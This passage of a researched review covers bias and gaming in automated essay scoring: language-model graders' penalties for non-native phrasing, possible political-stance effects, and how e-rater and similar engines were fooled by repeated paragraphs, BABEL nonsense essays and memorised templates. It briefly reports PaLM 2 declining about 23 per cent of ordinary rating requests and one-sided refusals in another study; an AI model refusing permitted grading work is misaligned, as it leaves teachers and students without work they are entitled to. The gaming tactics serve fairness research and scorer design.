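A grader could treat second-language writers differently because it picks up signs of their background in the text. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues tested this idea at Monash University with 5,592 essays from the PERSUADE collection. They asked GPT-4o to guess whether each writer was a native English speaker and, in a separate session, to score the essay.

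GPT-4o gave a definite answer on whether the writer was a native speaker for almost every essay, and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers. On an essay question about summer projects, only 26 of 875 writers were non-native, and GPT-4o's error rate implies that it labelled at least 89 native speakers as non-native. It did better than always answering "native" on only one of the six essay questions, the one about distance learning.

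Yang and colleagues then compared scoring errors. Among students whose background GPT-4o had identified correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the rest, it was 0.04 points smaller. In a regression on all the essays, errors for non-native writers were also larger when the model had correctly identified them as non-native. This result was significant for three questions, significant in the opposite direction for one, and not significant for the other two. Two-thirds of the non-native writers had answered the distance-learning question, so the overall result depends heavily on it.

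Even a consistent result would not show that recognising a writer's language background changed the score. Non-native writers who make many errors are easier to identify, and their essays may also be harder to score accurately. The native speakers whom GPT-4o mistook for non-native may have been weaker writers, and leaving them out of the correctly identified group would make native speakers' essays look easier to score. A better test would submit the same essay twice and change only the writer's stated language background.

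### Too few examples in the training data

English learners are a minority in most American schools, so a model fine-tuned on ordinary school data sees relatively few of their answers. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, varied the share of English learners' answers in the training data. They used short answers to 21 questions from California's grade 8 science test, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they fine-tuned BERT separately on four training sets of the same size: English learners' answers only, other students' answers only, a natural mixture, and an equal mixture.

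For the 11 questions with about 1,000 or more answers from English learners, no version significantly changed the gap between the two groups' average scores. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because five of the questions were compared separately, and the statistical test Guo and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five questions. The test could not have found a significant difference in that comparison, however consistent the results were. The results for the six largest questions are more reassuring, with a median gap of 0.543 points for the natural mixture and 0.539 for the human raters.

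For the ten questions with only about 200 answers from English learners, the training data made a difference:

| Scorer | Median gap between English learners and others | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.49 | – |
| BERT, natural mixture | 0.47 | 76% |
| BERT, equal mixture | 0.37 | 76% |
| BERT, English learners only | 0.14 | 54% |

The smaller gaps do not necessarily mean fairer scoring. A program that gave random scores would have no gap, and the version trained only on English learners was much less accurate. The version trained on the equal mixture kept its accuracy, but the researchers could not tell whether it had corrected a bias or scored some other students too low. They recommend training on the natural mixture.

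Average scores can also hide a difference in who gets the top score. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same test, fine-tuned BERT on small samples of answers to five questions, with a natural mix of students. Human raters already gave English learners the top score less often than other students. The fine-tuned model widened that difference by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4 to 9.0 per cent of the original difference.

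The likely cause is that training reduces the average error over all the answers. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1 per cent of them, so getting those wrong barely affects the average. The program therefore learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students, and may treat their phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge. The effect on these questions was small, but a school or district that trains a grader on its own students' answers would often have even fewer top-scoring answers by English learners.

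### The same answer in non-native English

The studies so far compare different students, who may differ in many ways besides language. Jadhav and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment on informal wording by also rewriting the same answers with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The changes included unusual prepositions, misused articles and direct translations, as in the mathematics example "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8."

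Non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 1.35 points out of 10 with Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.90 points with Qwen 2.5 72B. Both penalties were larger than those for ordinary grammar errors. In mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty for any of the three changes was the 0.40 points that Qwen took off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

The difference between subjects is probably due in large part to the fact that a grader can check that *x* = 4 however the answer is worded, but can't check an argument in the same way. The mathematics answers were also all correct, and both models gave most of them near-perfect scores. Partly correct answers leave more room for judgement, so language might affect their scores more.

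Both models had instructions to ignore grammar and style, so the deductions on essays were errors by the experiment's own standard. The size of these deductions is less certain, because Jadhav and colleagues did not match the amount of non-native phrasing to what real students write, and some rewritten sentences may have been less clear than the originals.

### When language errors are part of the test

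Whether a penalty for non-native English is unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. A science test should measure knowledge of science, so grammar should matter only where it makes an answer impossible to understand. The TOEFL measures English, and its raters are supposed to give lower scores for frequent errors. Wang and colleagues treat content and language as separable in their own work, but warn that this may not hold for tests that also assess expression.

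Even when a test is meant to measure English, a grader can be biased in how it counts errors. Japanese and Korean have no equivalent of "a" and "the", so speakers of those languages often leave them out. German speakers make other mistakes, such as putting a verb in the wrong place. If both kinds of error harm an essay equally but a grader deducts more for missing articles, it treats Japanese and Korean speakers unfairly. Researchers could test for this by adding equally serious errors of each kind to separate copies of the same essay and comparing the scores. The offsets in Gayed's study are consistent with such a bias but do not demonstrate it.

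School essays fall between these cases because the rubric usually covers both ideas and language. Separate scores for each trait can show whether language errors affect scores that should not depend on them. In Huang and Wilson's study, English-learner status explained 1.2 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's errors in scoring the development of ideas, after allowing for the human score. This effect was small but statistically significant for GPT-4o, and it was not significant for Gemini or Claude.

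Kucia and colleagues provide more detail from 6,482 essays by English learners, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. These are the average differences between Llama 3.1 70B and the human raters when the instructions simply listed the traits:

| Trait | Model score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 |
| Syntax | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 |
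| Grammar | −1.04 |
| Conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) | −1.05 |

The model graded the details of language much more harshly than cohesion. When it was given the full rubric, the difference for grammar narrowed only to −0.95, and the difference for cohesion widened to −0.55.

These figures show that the model was harsh about grammar, but not whether it is harsher on English learners than on native speakers, because all the writers were learners. Its grammar scores also varied less than the human raters' scores, so they fell furthest below those scores, on average, for the learners whom the raters had scored highest. In a class that mixes native speakers and English learners, the model could either widen or narrow the gap between the two groups.

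Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged the essays by the standard of an ideal native speaker, because the instructions did not say that the writers were learning English. Human raters who know this may overlook errors that do not obscure the meaning. Researchers could test this explanation simply by adding the information to the instructions.

A grader may also be unable to separate grammar from the other traits. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for this separation inside 25 small language models, using responses from an English test for university students in Taiwan. They had another model damage one trait at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, in 26 high-scoring responses. By comparing a model's internal activity on the original and damaged versions, they found a pattern associated with each trait. They then strengthened or weakened these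 patterns as the model scored responses.

When a response had damaged grammar, adjusting a model's grammar pattern changed the score only slightly more than adjusting its vocabulary pattern did, by about 2 per cent of the effect. The difference should have been much larger if the model handled grammar separately. The patterns for different traits were partly distinct on the longer tasks, but changing any of them moved the score in much the same way, as if the models had one general control for quality.

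This could explain why Jadhav and colleagues' instruction to ignore grammar did not work, but the link is speculative. Huang and colleagues studied models that had at most about 10 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, while Llama and Qwen are several times larger and have had that training. Each pattern also came from no more than 12 pairs of responses.

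## Does an essay's opinion or subject matter change its grade?

Language-model graders can follow an argument, so they could favour essays that take one side of a political question. No published experiment seems to have measured how often this happens by having language models grade equally good student essays on opposite sides. In the closest studies, models rated short political statements or answered political questions themselves. These studies give reason to suspect an effect on some subjects, such as the status of Taiwan, but they don't show how many points a student would lose.

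An essay's content can distort its grade in four ways:

- The grader gives higher scores to one side of a contested question.
- The grader reacts to something the writer reveals, such as nationality, religion or a personal experience.
- The grader gives unusual or creative work a lower score than it deserves.
- The grader ignores content, so false statements cost nothing.

### False statements and feature-based engines

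Feature-based engines are the most vulnerable to false statements. None of e-rater's features checks a claim against the facts. "The Union defeated the Confederacy" and "The Confederacy defeated the Union" contain the same words and no grammatical errors, so an essay would get practically the same score with either sentence. According to Zhang, trained human raters could judge factual correctness and the quality of an argument, but the automated systems of 2013 could not.

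For the same reason, an essay's opinion can hardly affect the score such an engine gives it. Changing "should" to "should not" throughout an essay only adds the word "not" a few times. Opinion could still have a small effect through e-rater's topic-vocabulary features. If most top-scoring essays about school uniforms argued for them, an essay against uniforms might use fewer of the words that earn credit.

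A language model has usually learned who won the American Civil War, so it can detect a false statement about the winner. Whether it takes off points for the error depends on the rubric and how the model applies it. Because the model can interpret sentences, it can also identify the writer's position and favour or penalise that position.

### Human graders and students' politics

Experiments with human graders have found little political bias. *Do professors favor liberal students?* (Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne, 2024) describes a 2015 study by Musgrave and Rom in which instructors graded essays that strongly supported the Republican or the Democratic Party. The researchers described the students who wrote them as Republicans or Democrats. Liberal instructors did not mark conservative students down.

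Graders who see a student's party may suspect the purpose of the study and take care to be fair. Woodzicka and colleagues therefore used a subtler cue. They showed 98 American professors the same short argument for keeping dining halls open all night, along with a photograph of the student. She had either pink streaks in her hair and a nose ring, or pearls and her hair in a bun. Professors who saw the first photograph judged her to be more liberal, but the two groups' ratings of her logic did not differ significantly.

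The study could have missed a moderate bias. If half the professors saw each photograph, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about half a point on the six-point scale, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The essay was about dining halls, so the experiment tested reactions to the student rather than to a political opinion.

Inside Higher Ed reports that the sociologist Markus Kemmelmeier found no widespread link between students' political views and their course grades, though liberal students seemed to get lower grades in some disciplines that conservative students favour. Grades alone can't show whether those students faced bias or did weaker work.

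### Ratings of political statements

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) is the closest test of this question in language models. Germani and Spitale had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement, from 0 to 100 per cent. When the instructions did not name an author, average agreement across all topics was above 90 per cent for every combination of rater and writer.

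Taiwan's sovereignty was the clearest exception. On this subject, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with its own statements averaged 91.7 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for Grok 2's statements. Its written reasoning showed a conflict between judging the quality of the argument and following the Chinese government's position.

A teacher can disagree with an essay and still give it full marks, so the models' agreement ratings are not equivalent to grades. The high averages are also weak evidence of how the models would treat opposing views, because the models wrote the statements themselves and often took similar positions. On healthcare, for example, all four supported universal access, so their ratings do not indicate how they would score a case against it.

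*Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (2025) had ChatGPT score the quality of sociology articles from competing schools of thought. Telling it to support an article's own school made little difference compared with neutral instructions. Telling it to support a rival school and oppose the article's own produced the lowest average score in 14 of 16 cases. A viewpoint in the instructions can therefore lower a quality score, which matters for teachers who write opinions into their grading instructions. The result does not show that ChatGPT applies a viewpoint of its own.

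### From political leanings to grades

Much more research concerns models' political answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took a 62-question political test. All six scored left of centre, with averages between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to +2. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that GPT's default answers had higher approval among people on the liberal side of an issue than among those on the conservative side, with average scores of 0.72 and 0.60.

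These results would imply unfair grades only if a model also gave higher quality scores to essays that match its usual answers. That step is missing from the evidence, and there are several reasons not to assume it:

- **A lean on a questionnaire may not carry over to other tasks.** Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that 66 models agreed more with left-wing than right-wing Swiss politicians on a questionnaire. When nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda, the questionnaire results did not predict their votes.
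- **The lean changes with the user.** In the study of six models, answers shifted to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican.
- **Models with different leanings can make similar judgements.** In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), four models with different reported leanings matched human labels of partisan bias about as well as GPT-4o did.

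The best evidence of a link between opinion and score comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train chatbots. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had three reward models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, especially on climate change, but the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

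Like a grader, a reward model gives a text a single score. But these models scored short statements without a rubric, and a student's essay has much more to judge than its conclusion.

### An experiment with the stance reversed

A direct test would use pairs of essays with the same argument structure and opposite conclusions. Here is the outline of an invented pair:

| Part | For a higher minimum wage | Against a higher minimum wage |
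|---|---|---|
| Claim | The city should raise its minimum wage. | The city should not raise its minimum wage. |
| Reason | Many workers can't afford their rent. | Many small shops can't afford higher wages. |
| Evidence | In a survey of 40 towns, workers' incomes rose by 5 per cent after an increase. | In a survey of 40 towns, workers' hours fell by 5 per cent after an increase. |
| Objection and reply | Some shops may cut jobs, but most could raise prices slightly. | Some workers need more money, but tax credits could help them. |

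Researchers would turn each outline into a full essay, keeping length, vocabulary and the number of errors equal. They would repeat this for many political questions and, for comparison, some non-political ones. The grader would score each essay several times in separate sessions to average out random variation.

More pairs help much more than more repetitions. Suppose that accidental differences in quality between the two essays in a pair have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that repeated scores of the same essay have one of 0.4. With *n* pairs and *k* scores per essay, the standard error of the average gap is

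$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{n} + \frac{2 \times 0.4^2}{nk}}$$

Scoring ten pairs of essays ten times each would give a margin of error of about ±0.33 points. Scoring the same essays a hundred times each would reduce it only to ±0.31, but scoring a hundred pairs ten times each would reduce it to ±0.10.

The hardest problem is that one side may be easier to argue well, even with the same outline. A panel of human raters, split evenly between supporters of each side, could estimate the difference in quality. If the automated grader gave the left-leaning essays an average of 4.3 and the right-leaning ones 4.0, the raw gap would be 0.3 points. If the panel's averages were 4.1 and 3.9, then 0.2 points of that gap would probably reflect quality, leaving an estimated stance effect of 0.1.

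Using a language model to write the essays could itself create a gap between the two sides. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argued both for and against positions they had taken in earlier answers, and a language-model judge tended to rate the arguments against those positions as clearer and better supported. Human writers who each argued both sides would avoid that problem, although the panel would still need to check their work.

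Differences in wording are another possible cause of the political gap. To check for this in a second set of reward models, trained to prefer true statements, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program on the same data using only short sequences of words. If the program had shown the same gap, wording would have been a likely explanation, but it did so for only one of four training sets.

A similar experiment on international conflicts, *Poli-Bias* (2026), swapped the countries in otherwise identical tasks and had Claude compare the two answers. The results changed little when a model from another company did the scoring or when the countries' names were hidden. *Poli-Bias* also counted it as unequal treatment when a model refused the task for only one of the two countries. A test of essay grading should count one-sided refusals too, since leaving them out could hide the most severe penalties.

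### Identity and experience in the essay

Removing a student's name from an essay does not remove personal details in the text, such as the phrase "as a Catholic" or a description of arriving as a refugee. Germani and Spitale's study suggests how a grader might react to such details. When they attributed statements to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement with the statements fell by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points on international politics, while o3-mini's and Mistral's changed by less than 5.

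The researchers think the models' responses reflected an expectation that people share their government's position, so agreement fell when a statement did not match that position. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero when the author was Chinese. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal healthcare fell from 95 per cent to zero when the author was American.

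A student who mentions growing up in China and then criticises Chinese policy might lose points in the same way. The experiment did not test this directly, because it gave the author's nationality in the instructions rather than in the text and measured agreement rather than quality.

Revealing an opinion could also help a writer. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), biographies that stated a liberal or conservative ideology moved models' answers towards that ideology. Stated ideology had a larger effect than any other biographical detail in every model analysed. A grader that adapted to an essay's writer in this way might judge the argument more favourably.

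Human graders can react to identity too. Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes an experiment in which teachers gave lower marks to a second-grade writing sample when a name suggested that the child was Black. The difference almost disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria. No one has tested whether a detailed rubric would similarly reduce the effect of identity on a language model's grades.

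Researchers could test whether subject matter affects an essay's grade by changing one detail, such as a church youth group to a mosque youth group, and keeping the rest of the essay the same. The two details must be equally relevant to the argument. For example, a nurse's account of a hospital ward may be good evidence in an essay about healthcare, so a higher score for including it would not be bias.

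### Unusual writing and sensitive subjects

Several findings suggest that language-model graders may undervalue original work. The University of Cambridge reports on a study of university marking in which AI gave middling marks to all submissions and was least accurate on the best and worst essays. Such a grader would give too low a mark to an excellent original essay and too high a mark to a failed experimental one. This pattern differs from a bias against originality, though both would harm the best creative writers.

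Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, report better results from AI judges that their company sells to schools. The judges pick the better of two pieces of children's creative writing and agree with human judges about 82 to 83 per cent of the time. Two human judges agree with each other about 85 per cent of the time.

These averages could still hide a serious problem with a few unusual pieces. Suppose that 5 per cent of pairs included an unusual piece, and that the AI agreed with humans on only 50 per cent of those pairs, no better than chance, but on 85 per cent of the rest. Its overall agreement would be about 83 per cent (0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 50), close to what the company found. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves say that AI still struggles with writing unlike its training data.

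A model may refuse to score essays on some subjects. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Google's PaLM 2 failed to return about 23 per cent of the requested ratings, mostly because of its content policies. The affected arguments included some about pornography and others with offensive statements. Newer models may refuse less often, but a school would still need a person to read any essay that a model refused to score.

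### When a lower grade for content is fair

A history essay should lose points for getting a major event wrong, and a psychology paper may need evidence from research. An answer to a different question also deserves a low score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested whether their scoring system, which uses GPT-5 models, penalizes such answers. They took 545 short answers about how to handle situations such as a conflict between friends and paired each one with a question it had not been written for. The system scored the mismatched answers much lower.

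A fair deduction can be hard to distinguish from a penalty for the writer's opinion. In 2025, a University of Oklahoma student received a zero on a psychology paper that cited the Bible and called belief in multiple genders "demonic". She filed a complaint and the university placed an instructor on leave, according to AP's *Oklahoma university instructor on leave after failing Bible-based essay on gender*. IBTimes UK's *University of Oklahoma Professor Hits Back in Essay Row* reports that the teaching staff replied that the paper did not answer the assignment's questions and lacked empirical support.

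The zero alone cannot settle that dispute. A useful comparison would be a paper that took the opposite view but answered the assignment no better and offered equally little research. If that paper also received a zero, the requirements could explain the grade. If it received a much higher mark, the student's opinion would be a more likely cause. Researchers could test a language-model grader the same way, by removing the evidence from two essays with opposing views and checking whether each loses the same number of points.

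Even an accurate grader may give different average scores to two sides of a question when one side has better evidence. An essay denying that humans are warming the climate disputes well-established science, so it may deserve a lower score for accuracy. A grader's preference for one side on tax rates is harder to justify this way, because people can accept the same facts and still disagree about what is fair. Tests of whether an essay's opinion affects its grade should therefore report results for questions of fact and questions of value separately.

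### Stance effects compared with severity

On most subjects, an essay's opinion would probably affect its grade less than a language model's severity, which was 0.9 points for GPT-4o in the ETS test that The Hechinger Report described. On healthcare, o3-mini agreed 95 per cent with its own statements and 88.5 per cent with Grok 2's. If essay scores varied by the same share of a 1-to-6 scale, the difference would be roughly 0.3 points. DeepSeek Reasoner's gap on Taiwan would equal 1.8 points, so for some subjects and models the effect of opinion could be larger than GPT-4o's severity.

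A small penalty for arguing one side can do more harm than a larger penalty on every essay. If a grader takes 0.9 points off every essay, the ranking stays the same, and a school can correct the scores by adding the points back. If it takes 0.3 points only from essays that argue one side, those writers fall behind classmates who wrote equally well, and some could lose a prize or a college place.

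## How were earlier scoring engines fooled by length, vocabulary and keywords?

A feature-based engine relies on stand-ins for good writing, such as long paragraphs and uncommon words, which a writer can produce without writing well. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging how well read people are by the books on their shelves, which usually works but fails when people buy books as decoration.

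An engine's weights come from essays by students who were mostly trying to write well. Suppose every extra 100 words in those essays goes with a human score half a point higher, because better writers also tend to be faster. An engine trained on the essays might then add half a point for every extra 100 words, even when a weak writer added them by repeating a paragraph.

Researchers have shown that several engines gave high scores to padded, memorised or even meaningless text. They have much less evidence on how many points an ordinary student gains this way.

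### Writers who knew how e-rater worked

In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick the program, and explained how it worked, including which cue words it looked for. Twenty-seven people took part, including linguistics professors, ETS writing specialists and university students. The researchers asked each participant to answer two GRE questions twice, once to get a higher score than the essay deserved and once to get a lower one. Two trained readers scored the resulting 63 essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

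The writers predicted the direction of e-rater's error for 54 essays. This table compares e-rater's scores with the average of the two readers' scores, on a six-point scale:

| | Meant to score too high | Meant to score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| E-rater erred as predicted | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| – by half a point | 6 | 4 |
| – by 1 to 1.5 points | 12 | 3 |
| – by 2 points or more | 8 | 3 |

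It was much easier to get too high a score from e-rater than too low a score. Writers could raise a bad essay's score without improving the essay, by adding long paragraphs and cue words. To get too low a score, they had to write a good essay without the features e-rater counts, which good essays usually contain. The essays that scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English.

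The gap between the two success rates may exist partly because e-rater tended to overscore unusual essays of every kind. That tendency would have made more of the high predictions come true and more of the low ones fail.

The most successful tactic was to repeat paragraphs several times. It also worked well to repeat a paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the other sentences in a different order. Other writers got high scores for rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE adds that some essays received a 6 from e-rater but very low scores from human readers. These essays repeated key phrases from the question and simply agreed with it, though the task was to analyse it.

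E-rater's scores correlated at only .42 and .37 with those of the two readers, whose own scores correlated at .82. These figures are weak evidence of e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays, because the writers had set out to make it disagree with the readers. The study is better evidence that well-informed people could trick that version of the program. According to a 2014 summary by Powers and colleagues, ETS responded by adding flags for repetition, which send an essay straight to human raters.

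### Essay length

Long essays tend to get higher scores from human raters too. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* brings together data from College Board research and from tests at MIT. The first column of figures gives the share of the variation in scores that length accounts for, and the second gives the correlation, which is the square root of that share.

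| Time allowed | Variation accounted for by length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

In e-rater, length affects scores mainly through two features, organization and development. Perelman cites work by Attali and Powers at ETS, who found that both features were so closely related to word count that they could use it instead. Short texts can therefore score badly. Mark Shermis, who led the 2012 comparison of scoring programs, ran Abraham Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines, and it received only 2s and 3s.

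Perelman blames the timed test for the strong link between length and score. Students have 25 minutes to write about a general topic they may never have considered, which hardly anyone has to do outside an exam. With no time to think or revise, they produce essays that differ mainly in length. The link weakens when students have more time or know the subject. In one set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, length accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the variation in grades. On this view, an engine that agrees with human raters on timed tests does so largely by measuring length, and would be much less useful for other kinds of writing.

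The main defense of rewarding length is that better writers also write more in a fixed time. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, describe a natural link between length and the ability to write well under time pressure. Deane has argued that people who produce text easily have more attention left for their argument. Perelman objects that much of the research behind this claim was on schoolchildren who wrote for 12 or 15 minutes, and that a 30-minute essay on a computer partly tests typing.

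Perelman's figures for different time limits fit both explanations. Given three days, a slow but able student can write as much as a fast one, so length would stop indicating ability even if it had done so in the 25-minute test. Longer assignments also usually specify a range of lengths, and when length hardly varies, its correlation with scores shrinks. The students and tasks also differed.

Human scores for very long GRE essays give the reply some support. ETS originally kept essays of more than 800 words out of e-rater. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, among essays of 800 to 1,000 words, human raters had given the top score to 35 per cent of issue essays and 74 per cent of argument essays. ETS therefore raised the limit to 1,000 words. Many of those essays were presumably very good, although human raters may also give too much credit for length.

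To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change an essay's length without changing the writer's ability. The 2001 study did this with essays that repeated paragraphs. The repetition added no ideas, yet e-rater gave those essays far higher scores than the human readers did. So even if length is a fair sign of ability in honest essays, e-rater also gave credit for length that had nothing to do with ability.

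### The BABEL generator

According to Perelman in *BABEL Generator*, supporters of automated scoring had replied to earlier demonstrations by saying that expert writers could trick the engines but students could not. In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, tested this claim by building a program less intelligent than any student, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL). The user types one to three keywords, and BABEL fills grammatical sentence patterns with long, rare words. One essay about theatre contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

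The team finished the program in four weeks, meeting once a week. Its essays received high scores from all four engines the team could use:

- e-rater
- My Access, a classroom version of IntelliMetric
- LightSide
- EASE, which MIT developed for the online-course provider edX

Pearson refused Perelman access to its engine in 2012. Perelman gives detailed results only for e-rater, which he tested through a website where GRE candidates could pay for practice scores. Of 38 BABEL essays, 16 received a 6, 18 a 5 and four a 4. The site's automatic comments on top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue". The site would not score another essay, which was 1,071 words long.

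BABEL normally wrote about 500 words. To make longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random. The list of scores and word counts that Perelman published shows a strong effect of length:

| Words | Essays | Average score | Essays with a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 621–946 | 12 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 5.7 | 14 |

The correlation between word count and score is 0.74. None of these essays contained an argument, so better writing cannot explain why the longer ones scored higher. But the longer essays also had more paragraphs, so the table shows the combined effect of length and paragraph structure. Length wasn't the only factor, since even 500 words of nonsense usually received a 4.

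In 2019 the news site Motherboard repeated the experiment with two BABEL essays, and each scored 4 out of 6. Most of the 2014 essays had scored higher, but four of the five shortest had also scored 4.

E-rater was the only grader on the practice site, whereas the real GRE at the time used it only to check human scores. The experiment therefore shows that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text, but not that a GRE candidate could have got a 6 this way.

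### ETS's detector and Perelman's rejoinder

Cahill and colleagues at ETS responded with a program that detects BABEL essays. They trained it on BABEL essays and real ones written in good faith, using features that e-rater already computed, and it told the two apart with 100 per cent accuracy. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 76, or about one in 5,700. Human raters had already given each of those 76 the lowest score or judged it impossible to score, so the detector posed almost no risk to honest students. ETS obtained a patent in December 2023 naming Cahill and colleagues as inventors.

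Perelman called the detector a solution to a problem that did not exist, because no student can run BABEL during an exam. Cahill and colleagues had also written that students were unlikely to produce text as incoherent as BABEL's. Perelman worried instead that students could learn BABEL's methods, such as padding sentences and memorising rare words, and that a detector trained on BABEL's output would almost certainly miss them.

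Perelman also pointed to the scores that a 2016 version of e-rater still gave BABEL essays in the ETS study. Cahill and colleagues did not name the tests, so the descriptions in this table rely partly on Perelman's identification of them.

| Task | Scores for BABEL essays, 2016 e-rater |
|---|---|
| GRE issue essay | Mostly 4, the rest 3 |
| GRE argument essay | Mostly 3, the rest 4 |
| Essay for trainee teachers | About three-quarters 5 |
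| TOEFL opinion essay | Mostly 4 |
| TOEFL summary of two sources | Almost all 5 |

These scores would not have counted on a real high-stakes test, because ETS typically sends flagged essays to a human. But they support Perelman's point about the engine itself. The 2016 version added measures of coherence and grammar, and its scores for BABEL essays fell on some tasks, yet it could still give a 5 to nonsense. The detector stopped the extreme cases but did not correct the scoring formula, which would still apply to a padded essay that made enough sense to pass the detector.

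Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general method, which measures how closely the words in an essay relate in meaning. One BABEL essay included the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Replacing the last words with "rowdy to greed" makes the question simpler but no more sensible, so rare words are only part of the problem. The method could in principle catch nonsense from any source. In the study, it only partly separated BABEL essays from real ones, and its success depended on the task.

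### Rarer words

BABEL's essays combined length, rare words, linking phrases and mostly correct grammar, so their scores do not show how much each contributed. Bejar, Flor and two other ETS researchers tested vocabulary separately in 2014, in a study that Cahill and colleagues summarise. They used a program to randomly replace up to 5 per cent of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. This imitated a student who memorises a list of impressive words and substitutes them during the test.

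Between 80 and 90 per cent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. If the rest each gained one point, the average gain across all the essays was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. A student whose essay was just below the border between two scores might benefit, but most would gain nothing from learning the list.

Perelman objects that replacing 5 per cent of the words is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay. More replacements might well have raised scores further, but they would also be harder for a student to manage, since a rare synonym often fits a sentence badly and a misused word could count as an error. The study is good evidence that light use of this tactic has a small effect, but it does not show how a heavily coached student would do.

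### Memorised passages and templates

Students were memorising writing for tests before automated engines scored real ones. Perelman recounts a Brooklyn College case, described in 1983, in which human readers found a batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers recognised test preparation at once. An engine that scores essays one at a time and counts linking words would probably have raised the essays' scores.

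ETS researchers suggested that memorised passages also explained e-rater's high scores for writers from mainland China. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS developed software to find such passages by comparing each GRE essay with those of other candidates.

A memorised essay works only if it fits the question, so some students memorise templates with gaps for the topic instead. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes their use on the Pearson Test of English, which people take to qualify for jobs, university places and residence permits. Test-preparation companies and social media influencers promote templates as a sure way to a high score. One template opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. It is more than 200 words long and has only four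 gaps, so a student could add a few words to produce a complete essay with advanced vocabulary and plenty of linking phrases.

Even trained raters find templates hard to identify. When two raters at Pearson labelled 4,000 responses as templated or not, they agreed on 77 per cent. Raters often mistake a template for the student's own writing at first, and become suspicious only after reading almost the same sentences several times.

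Samant and colleagues built a detector that compares each response with a list of known templates. In a test on 106 responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that used templates heavily and flagged none of the other 51. Some of the responses it missed contained templates that were not on the list. In real use, the share of responses it caught jumped after each update and then fell again, as influencers told their followers that "the algorithm" had changed and recommended new templates.

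This pattern is strong evidence that ordinary candidates, not just researchers, try to exploit automated scoring. It doesn't show how much they gained, because Samant and colleagues did not compare human and machine scores for essays with and without templates. They do report that online advice has changed, with more recent videos telling candidates to address the question, write more than a single word in each gap and avoid grammar errors. A candidate who follows that advice is doing much of what the test is meant to measure.

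### Keyword lists

Some programs that mark short answers are much easier to game than e-rater. The best-known case involved Edgenuity, an online-course platform. More than 20,000 US schools were using it six months into the Covid-19 pandemic, including those in 20 of the 25 largest US districts, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

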